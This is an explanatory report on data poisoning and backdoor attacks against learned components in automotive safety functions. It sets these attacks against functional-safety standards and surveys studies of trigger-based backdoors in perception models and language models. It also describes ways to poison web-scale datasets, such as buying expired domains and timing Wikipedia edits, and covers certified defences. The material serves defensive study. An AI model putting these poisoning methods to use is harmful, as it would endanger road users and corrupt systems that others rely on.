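# Integrity of training data and pretrained models in safety-critical supply chains

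## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and why do they trouble functional safety?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. An attacker can also tamper with a finished model before another company builds on it, which is known as model poisoning. These attacks were first a computer security topic, but they now also concern product safety because some safety functions use learned components. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a neural network uses camera images to detect whether a person is standing in front of the car.

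Engineers already have a mature discipline for keeping such functions safe, but they developed it to deal with parts that wear out and people who make mistakes, not with deliberate attacks.

### Functional safety, ASIL and the safety case

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems acceptably low. The general standard is IEC 61508, which ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), adapts for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. It covers fire, electric shock and toxicity only when a malfunction directly causes them.

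Malfunctions come from two sources. A random hardware failure happens when, say, a memory cell flips or a solder joint cracks. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. *Functional safety*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, summarizes how engineers usually handle both. They assess random failures with probabilities and control them with diagnostics, redundancy and degraded operating modes. They rely on rigorous processes, suitable methods and verification to guard against systematic failures.

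A system's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, determines how much rigour it needs. Engineers list the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. They rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. The rating gives a level from A to D. The vocabulary volume of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines that level as determining which requirements and safety measures apply, with D the most stringent. Engineers therefore use an ASIL to set requirements for development, not to measure the finished product.

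The results of all this work go into a safety case. ISO 26262, as reproduced on the Korean glossary page *ISO 26262 용어*, defines a safety case as an argument that functional safety is achieved, supported by evidence from the work products of development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. It follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing the safety of machine learning, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence covering matters from data management to deployment. The safety case was large even for a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions.

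### How companies make a learned component

In conventional software, engineers write the rules that the program follows. A machine learning component instead infers its rules from data (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023, *Automotive Perception Software Development*), so anyone who shapes that data also influences the rules it learns.

Our running example is a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking, developed by a first-tier supplier (a company that sells whole systems directly to carmakers) and installed by a carmaker. Cameras in the carmaker's fleet collect street images, and the supplier pays a labelling firm to draw a box around every pedestrian in them. To save time and computing power, the supplier downloads a backbone, a network that a model publisher, such as a university or technology company, has already trained on a large general collection of images and released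 to the public. That earlier training is called pretraining. The backbone extracts useful features from an image, and further layers turn those features into boxes and class probabilities. The supplier trains the combined network on its own labelled street images, which is called fine-tuning, and tests it on images it kept out of training. It then delivers software and a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The carmaker integrates both, tests the vehicle and deploys it.

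Four organisations have now contributed to one safety function, and the carmaker at the end of the chain sees little of what the others did. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish automotive industry. The interviewees described opaque selection of training data and a lack of common measures of data quality, and carmakers had trouble specifying the data and labels they wanted from suppliers.

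Labelling also appears to be error-prone. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers, from a carmaker down to second-tier suppliers that provide data annotation. Some labelling guidelines left it unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Tight budgets had halved manual review rates, and misclassified objects remained in the unchecked data. One interviewee said that "annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things."

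Both studies are about data quality, and the errors they describe are unintentional. Such errors matter here because they make deliberate ones harder to recognize. If a few hundred workers in reflective vests are not labeled as pedestrians, a reviewer will probably blame the labeling guidelines rather than suspect tampering.

### The forms of poisoning

The reference vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and knows. Poisoning happens during training, whereas evasion fools a model whose training was not tampered with at run time, for instance with stickers on a road sign. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples, and NIST distinguishes three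 forms by their effect.

Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. An attacker might flip labels throughout the dataset until a pedestrian detector is useless. The attacker often has to corrupt a large share of the samples, and the attack is hard to hide because the model's standard performance figures also drop.

Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few inputs that the attacker chose. A variant, subpopulation poisoning, extends the error to everyone who shares some feature. A detector corrupted this way could miss people in wheelchairs but perform normally on everyone else, and if wheelchairs are rare in the test set, its average score would barely change. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against."

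Backdoor poisoning ties the error to a trigger. BadNets (2017), the first published example, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and assigned any image containing the patch to it. Later triggers are harder to spot. They include sunglasses and earrings that fool face recognition, natural-looking reflections, and patterns spread across the whole image. In clean-label attacks, the attacker alters images but cannot change their labels. These attacks usually need more poisoned samples, but they suit an attacker who can get images into a dataset and has no influence over the firm that labels them.

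Model poisoning has similar effects but changes the trained model directly. Most of the research concerns federated learning, where many participants send model updates to a central server, but NIST also lists the supply chain as a route of attack. One early method, TrojNN, derives a trigger from a trained network, then retrains the network on outside data that contain the trigger. Someone who only republishes a popular backbone could do this. NIST calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

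A backdoor attacker has two aims at once, which can be stated precisely with some notation. Here f is the model, x is an ordinary image, y is the correct answer for x, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and t is the answer the attacker wants.

- On clean inputs, f(x) = y about as often as for an honest model.
- On triggered inputs, f(T(x)) = t as often as possible.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the second equation holds. In the braking example, t is "no pedestrian". Suppose, with invented figures, that a clean detector finds 9,700 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test set. A backdoored one finds 9,690 but misses 95 of every 100 people who carry a bag with a certain printed pattern. If no one in the test set carries such a bag, the two results differ by only ten pedestrians, a difference that could also come from ordinary retraining.

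The attacker must also have someone present the trigger at run time. Backdoors are the only attacks in NIST's taxonomy that require control over both the training data and the run-time input. Presenting the trigger is easy on a public road, where anyone can carry a bag or put up a poster. The following table for the pedestrian detector lists what an attacker at each step could change.

| Step | Party in the example | What an attacker there could change |
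|---|---|---|
| Collection | Carmaker's fleet | Images, but not their labels |
| Labelling | Labelling firm | Labels |
| Pretraining | Model publisher | The backbone's weights |
| Fine-tuning | Supplier | Data, weights and training code |
| Testing | Supplier and carmaker | The choice of test images, which can hide a backdoor but not create one |
| Deployment | Carmaker | The delivered weights file, by substitution |
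| Use on the road | Any passer-by | What the camera sees, including the trigger |

In *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”*, vehicle engineers Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) list training-data poisoning as a possible attack on object detection in automated driving. They also cite experiments in which physical triggers misled lane detection. The paper appeared in the house journal of HORIBA, whose subsidiary HORIBA MIRA sells safety and security assurance to carmakers, so they have some commercial interest in the problem, although the experiments they cite are academic work.

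### Why the methods of functional safety miss an adversary

Poisoning fits within the concepts of ISO 26262. The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a backdoored set of weights clearly meets that definition. The problem is that each of the standard's methods for dealing with faults assumes something about where faults come from.

To analyze random hardware failures, engineers assume that a component fails at a constant rate and calculate how likely it is that the diagnostics will miss a fault. A backdoor has no such rate, because it stays dormant until someone presents the trigger and then works nearly every time. Hazard ratings have the same problem because they depend partly on how often the vehicle meets a dangerous situation, and an attacker can create that situation at a crossing and time of their choosing.

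A poisoned dataset could reasonably be treated as one more systematic fault, to be controlled by careful process, and data reviews would catch some poisoning. A second annotator who checks a sample of images will notice crude mislabelling, whether or not it was deliberate. But these reviews are designed to find accidental mistakes, and an attacker can adapt to them. If the attacker knows that the supplier checks one image in twenty, or checks only for missing boxes, they can choose a corruption that passes, and the supplier may then follow every step of its process and still build the backdoor in.

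Inspecting the product helps less with a neural network than with ordinary code. Wooderson and colleagues describe traditional methods as breaking software down into units small enough to analyse and test one by one, such as a function with a few lines of C. A reviewer can read a malicious condition in such a function, but a neural network has no corresponding line because its behaviour is spread over all its weights.

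Learned components can also fail without any fault in the usual sense, as when the network is not good enough at recognising people in heavy rain. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers these performance limits. It asks engineers to find the triggering conditions that lead to hazardous behaviour and to make both known and unknown dangerous scenarios less likely. Despite the similar name, a triggering condition differs from a backdoor's trigger. A long enough test drive will encounter low sun, a triggering condition that occurs naturally, but a trigger that an attacker keeps secret may never appear, however long the testing. Borg and colleagues, writing while ISO 21448 was still in draft, report that SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, and they left security out of their paper for that reason. Their safety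 case, the open one closest to the pedestrian detector described here, therefore does not address poisoned datasets.

The newer specification for artificial intelligence in cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It again deals mainly with insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

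Redundancy, often the first remedy that comes to mind, may not help if the redundant elements share a poisoned model. ISO 26262 allows a developer to divide a demanding requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower ASIL, provided that the elements are sufficiently independent. If two suppliers build pedestrian detectors by fine-tuning the same poisoned backbone, the detectors look independent, but one root cause may disable both at the same moment, which the standard calls a common cause failure. Developers will not find this shared cause if they analyze only the suppliers' own hardware and code.

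### Two meanings of integrity

Safety engineers and security engineers use "integrity" to mean different things. Safety integrity, the sense used in "Automotive Safety Integrity Level" (ASIL), is how dependably a safety function works. Data integrity means that data have not been altered without authority. NIST uses the word in a related sense when it classes targeted and backdoor poisoning as "integrity violations", by which it means that the model produces the outputs an adversary wants.

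Either property can be lost without the other. If a disk error garbles a handful of street images before training, the data lose their integrity, but the emergency brake may work as dependably as before. The opposite case is more worrying. An employee of the labelling firm could deliberately leave the boxes off pedestrians who carry the patterned bag. If she has full authority to edit those labels and nobody changes the files after she saves them, the data keep their integrity by the strict definition even though the emergency brake has lost some of its safety integrity.

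## How many corrupted training examples does an attack need?

The employee at the labelling firm would not have to leave the boxes off many pedestrians. In published attacks on driving perception, researchers typically corrupted between about 0.5% and 10% of the training examples, and most of the backdoors worked on around 90% of inputs containing the trigger. Experiments on language models suggest that attacks may be easier than these percentages imply, because a few hundred corrupted examples can be enough however large the dataset is. Some training methods guarantee that the model's answer will not change if the number of corrupted examples stays within a limit, but on realistic images that limit is very low.

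### How a few examples teach a rule

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its total loss small. The loss, L, measures how far the model's answer for one example is from the label. With T(x) again the triggered image and t the attacker's answer, training on a poisoned dataset looks for the model f that minimises

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned examples.

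The developer's software processes a single list of images and labels, so it does not separate the two sums. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective but multiplies the second sum by a weight. An attacker who runs the training can raise that weight, while one who only supplies data has to add more examples.

The two sums hardly conflict, because the clean images do not contain the trigger, so learning to respond to it does not add errors on them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 of 100,000 street images are poisoned. A model that ignores the trigger gets the training labels wrong on those 500, while a model that has learned to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present gets all 100,000 right, so training favours the second model. The people in the poisoned images differ in clothing, posture and surroundings,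 which leaves the trigger as the simplest feature that predicts the attacker's label.

The effect is easiest to see in a handwritten-digit classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. If one corner is black in every ordinary image, its pixels have zero brightness, so their weights don't affect the result. Training can therefore set those weights to produce the attacker's answer when the corner is bright, without changing the results for ordinary digits. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in simple classifiers that worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images. One of these classifiers, a logistic regression that uses the same kind of weighted sum, lost no accuracy on clean digits when 5% of its training images were poisoned.

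A test on clean images measures only how well training has reduced the first sum, so the result barely moves.

### BadNets and the stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) corrupted the training data for traffic-sign detectors. They took 8,612 images of US signs and added copies in which a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, covered part of the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit". The three detectors trained on these data classified 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing one of these pictures as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies.

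The detector with the bomb trigger was 76.3% accurate on genuine speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean detector, a drop that doesn't show in the averages. A developer might have noticed it by comparing the two, but a developer who receives only the finished detector can't make that comparison.

The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph and did no driving test, but the result showed that a trigger inserted digitally during training could work as a physical object.

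They then tested whether the backdoor would survive transfer to another country's signs. They kept the early layers of a backdoored US network and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for an equivalent network without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's was 70.2%. The backdoor survived but was weaker, since the network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

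Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. In their digit experiments, they treated 10% as a small share of images to poison. Later researchers assumed weaker attackers and poisoned much smaller shares.

### Lane detection and driving models

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed only that a data vendor or annotation service was dishonest. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones near the lane boundary, one upright and one lying on its side. They inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public dataset and annotated the lane boundaries in those images with a wrong direction. They then trained four types of lane detector and measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction that the detected lanes implied.

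On clean images the angle stayed below 3 degrees, as it did for unpoisoned models. On images with the cones it rose to between 16 and 26 degrees. Twenty poisoned images, or 0.55% of the training set, were enough to produce most of this increase. The test sets were small, with 50 clean and 50 triggered images, but the team also tried the attack on two unmanned vehicles. One misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees.

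In a second version of the attack, the poisoned images look normal and have correct annotations. They turn into images containing the trigger only when the training software shrinks them to its input size, so someone who reviews the annotation firm's work at full size would find nothing wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, designed a trigger that resembles mud on the road or the lens, so that it keeps working as the viewpoint and the weather change.

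Since 2025, researchers have extended these attacks to other driving functions. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) targets a camera-based collision warning system that estimates a car's distance partly from the size of the box around it. The researchers left every car labelled but shrank the boxes of cars that carried a patch, so that those cars would seem about 5 metres further away. They poisoned roughly 590 boxes, 4% of the 14,800 car boxes they considered suitable. The average distance error for cars with the patch grew from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, while the standard detection score hardly changed. They added a conspicuous patch to the images digitally, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would work on the road.

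Wang and colleagues attacked a vision-language model, which answers questions about camera images. Their backdoor activates only when there is graffiti on a wall and the question is in a different language. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a world model, which predicts how a traffic scene will develop. When a delivery rider in a yellow helmet appears, the model omits the rider from its prediction, so the car may no longer plan to avoid them.

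| Work | Function | Share poisoned | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane detection | Under 3% | About 96% |
| Shahzad and colleagues | Car detection for collision warning | 4% of suitable boxes | 96% |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and answers about driving scenes | 2.5% to 10% | 87% and 90% on average, for two model sizes |
| *BadDreamer* | Prediction of the traffic scene | 2.5% and 5% | 92.5% in the prediction, 86.2% in the planned path |

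These success rates are not directly comparable, because each team defined success for its own task. Other attacks use less obvious triggers or target other sensors. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training images contained it. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of nearby vehicles as the trigger, and *MOBA* (2025) extends physical triggers to laser scanners. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a reflection in the image makes the model give very long answers, which could delay driving decisions.

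A backdoor is more likely to be discovered if the model learns its trigger imprecisely. The *BadDreamer* backdoor also changed the planned path in 24.6% of scenes with a rider in blue and 31.4% of scenes with a yellow bicycle. Both might well appear in ordinary test drives. By contrast, *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports a red-balloon trigger with a 92% success rate and 0.3% false activations.

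The percentage of training data that an attack must poison varies. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that performed poorly at 1% poisoning became reliable at about 5%. Success also depends on the attack method. In experiments on robot control models with 1% of the training data poisoned, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports 78.2% success for a new method and 15.5% for the best earlier one. The new method also changes how the model learns from the poisoned examples, which someone who only supplies data could not do. Attacks may need less poison when some classes are much rarer than others. *RPP* (2026) reports over 95% success at 0.3% poisoning on datasets with this imbalance. Driving data are also imbalanced, with many cars and few wheelchairs.

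### A fixed share or a fixed number?

All these experiments express the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data, which implies that a larger dataset is harder to poison. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

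One hundred documents failed to install the backdoor, but 250 installed it at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack's success rate.

Producing gibberish is a mild and simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more corrupted examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

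*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea of a fixed number but reports a higher one. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a smaller language model, whether the model learned to send a hidden command to an outside tool depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the dataset was so small that 750 made up 49% of it, and success became common only from about 1,000. An attacker could not add poisoned examples without limit, because the backdoor stopped being hidden once they outnumbered clean ones. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one set of training conditions.

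It is still unclear whether vision models follow the same rule. The closest evidence comes from models that learn to match web images with their captions. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports a targeted attack without a trigger that succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples among 3 million. It succeeded 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million in a different dataset. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three. But the datasets differ in more than size, and each success rate comes from only 32 trained models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

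Models trained to match images with text appear to need much less poison than models trained on human labels. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that an attack needs to poison about 0.01% of the training data for the former, compared with 1% to 10% for the latter. It also shows that general methods for finding outliers can detect the poisoned examples with high accuracy.

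Another reason not to apply the number to a pedestrian detector is that training may repeat each example many times. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models in a single pass over the data, whereas Shahzad and colleagues trained their detectors for 200 passes, so each poisoned image could influence the weights 200 times. A detector might therefore need fewer poisoned examples than a language model, although it also has to learn a different kind of output.

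Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples makes a large practical difference. In a dataset of ten million street images, an attacker who needs 1% must corrupt 100,000 images. An attacker who needs 250 must corrupt only 0.0025% of the dataset, or 400 times fewer images. If the supplier reviews one image in twenty at random, or 500,000 in all, the reviewers will on average come across 5,000 corrupted images in the first case and 12 or 13 in the second. If the dataset grows to 100 million images, the first attacker needs a million corrupted images and the second still needs 250.

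### Training methods that tolerate a known number

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a training method that provably tolerates a limited number of corrupted training examples. The developer splits the training set into k partitions and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a partition based only on the example's content, so an attacker who adds an example cannot change which partition the others are in. At run time, all k models classify the input, and the class with the most votes is the output.

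Adding or removing one training example changes one partition, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

added or removed examples, apart from a small correction for ties. Suppose 51 models vote on an image, 36 for "pedestrian" and 15 for "no pedestrian". The gap is 21, so ρ is 10. Ten corrupted votes would leave the result at 26 to 25, and an eleventh could reverse it.

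The guarantee, or certificate, applies to one input at a time and holds whatever the attacker puts into the added examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not make the vote give the wrong result without poisoned training data.

On handwritten digits, at least half of the test images tolerated more than 500 added or removed training examples. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs, the figure was nine, and the vote classified only 70% of clean test images correctly. On German traffic signs, with 39,209 training images, the figure was 20 and the accuracy was 89%. The remaining test images may have had less protection or none. An altered image counts as one removal and one addition, so a tolerance of 20 covers only ten altered signs.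 Han and colleagues altered 20 lane images in their smallest attack, although that was a different task.

More partitions do not necessarily help, because each model then has less data to learn from. When Levine and Feizi increased the partitions from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-10, the typical tolerance dropped from nine examples to five and accuracy fell to 56%. The defence works much better if the attacker can change labels but not images, as at the labelling firm, because all the models can then learn general features from the full set of images. For at least half of the traffic signs, it tolerated 176 changed labels, and accuracy was about 96%.

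Later methods improve the bounds, but they may be close to a limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several models, which gives stronger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both this method and the earlier one it improves on are within a constant factor of the best possible tolerance to poisoning, if the conjecture is true and the underlying models learn from as little data as possible. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of how the individual models learn, and in some cases gets stronger guarantees from 10 partitions than from 1,000. It covers only changed labels, and its exact results for neural networks apply to an idealised, infinitely wide network.

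The computation that voting methods need is a further obstacle in a car. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that these methods can require thousands of models, all of which must run for every prediction. Even 50 would be a heavy load for a system that has to process each camera frame in time to brake. Voting is also designed for one label per image, whereas a pedestrian detector produces a varying number of boxes, so boxes that refer to the same person would first have to be matched across models.

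## Can an outsider get corrupted examples into the data that industry uses?

Most published poisoning experiments start with the corrupted examples already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could get them into datasets collected from the web. Carmakers and their suppliers train mostly on their own recordings, which neither method can corrupt directly. But they also use web data at several points in the process, and people outside the company handle or influence the recordings.

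### Buying expired domains

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves. This avoids storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can change the image behind it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher saw one image and a later downloader receives another.

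An attacker can corrupt a dataset without breaking into anything, by buying expired domains that once hosted its images. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, checked which of the expired ones were for sale, and ranked those by images per dollar to work out how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

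| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
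| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it. For $60, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images).

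The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the team bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error to every image request and logged where each request came from. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset and sent few unrelated requests. They still recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

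Someone who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, so an attacker has to find images whose captions already contain the right words. In a local copy of LAION-400M, the researchers picked 1,000 affordable images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They repeated this for ten words, each with a different picture, and trained a model on the result. The model assigned the attacker's word to 60% of the pictures. A second version tried to make an image filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe, and about 90% of the attempts worked. Each attempt used 0.00025% of the dataset. These attacks had no trigger and each targeted one fixed picture, so they don't show that a buyer of domains could plant a backdoor that works in new street scenes.

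The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, owned by a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but that result is weaker because about 183 million of its images had changed since release, apparently mostly for ordinary reasons, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand domains.

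### Timing an edit, and posting comments

The other attack by Carlini and colleagues, frontrunning, suits sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers of language models train on copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. An edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently.

Copying the English edition takes nearly a day and proceeds through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a given article:

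predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot).

Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. That estimate was uncertain by about half an hour, so they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copying. Roughly a third of the edits that volunteers revert stay up for longer than that. From these figures, the researchers estimated that malicious edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of those in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried it on that scale, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred examples would not have to make that many edits.

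Most training text comes from general web crawls, where an outsider cannot know which pages a developer will use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen if someone posted comments on many pages. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced these comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the software that prepares an open training set. The text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three shares suggests that inserted text would pass both steps on about 0.13% of crawled pages.

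An attacker would have to go through about 190,000 pages, only some 6,300 of them with comments, to place the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bots could do this, although websites may block them in ways that a stored page does not reveal, and other developers filter differently. The same analysis ruled out advertisements because their text does not appear in the pages that crawlers store.

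Even comments that get into the training data may have little effect. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The poisoned text raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 11 to 19 percentage points, but ordinary instruction training on clean data reduced the shift to about 2 or 3 points. That model had 1.3 billion weights. Comments can also corrupt only text data, so this route matters for a vehicle that contains a language model but hardly at all for a conventional pedestrian detector.

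### What the defences cost

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image. The downloader then discards any image that doesn't match. But websites often resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hash. When Carlini and colleagues compared CC-3M with its original images in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore loses more than half of the images still available. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a malicious image that passes the check.

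Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. This would catch 90% of reverted edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks legitimate to the moderators.

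By 2024, after the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six of the ten datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION sets) had added image hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, but users have to switch it on. Hashes do little if nobody checks them, and most of the download scripts in circulation ignored the ones PubFig and FaceScrub already had. Three more datasets were released without hashes after the researchers first published their findings. Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem.

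The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that such protection was missing almost everywhere. For anyone deciding whether to trust a downloaded dataset, that matters more than whether the weakness is new. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes both attacks as viable threats. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot vet it properly.

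### Public models inside a private pipeline

A supplier that records its own street footage may still depend on web data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a pipeline that selects training recordings using OpenStreetMap and image-text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an image or a phrase. Matching images and phrases get similar numbers, so an engineer can search millions of frames by typing "pedestrian at night". The pipeline also checks labels automatically with two public models: SAM, which outlines objects, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with text.

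OpenCLIP is also the software Carlini and colleagues used to train their poisoned model. Whether a particular copy is at risk depends on which images its publisher downloaded, when, and whether anyone checked hashes, and the supplier may know none of this. The same is true of a public backbone, but any corrupted weights would end up in the product itself, and their effect would depend on how fine-tuning changes them.

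A corrupted search model would cause harm indirectly. Suppose it placed pictures of people with the patterned bag close to the phrase "empty pavement". A search for pedestrians would then miss them, and an automatic label check might accept labels that left out their boxes. This is conjecture, since the published attack changed where the model placed single pictures, not a whole kind of scene. Even so, a supplier should list the models that select and check its data, as well as those it ships.

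### Crowd-sourced maps

Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, which had over 7.6 million contributors in June 2021, and it relies mostly on other contributors to catch vandalism. *Defacing the map* (2014) found that recognising vandalism usually took human judgement, and that an early automatic tool, which relied mainly on a contributor's reputation, had trouble telling vandalism from clumsy editing. *Ovid* (2022) still found only a few automated detectors. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* explains that the detector in *Ovid* learns from edits that someone has already reverted, so its examples of vandalism leave out any that nobody noticed.

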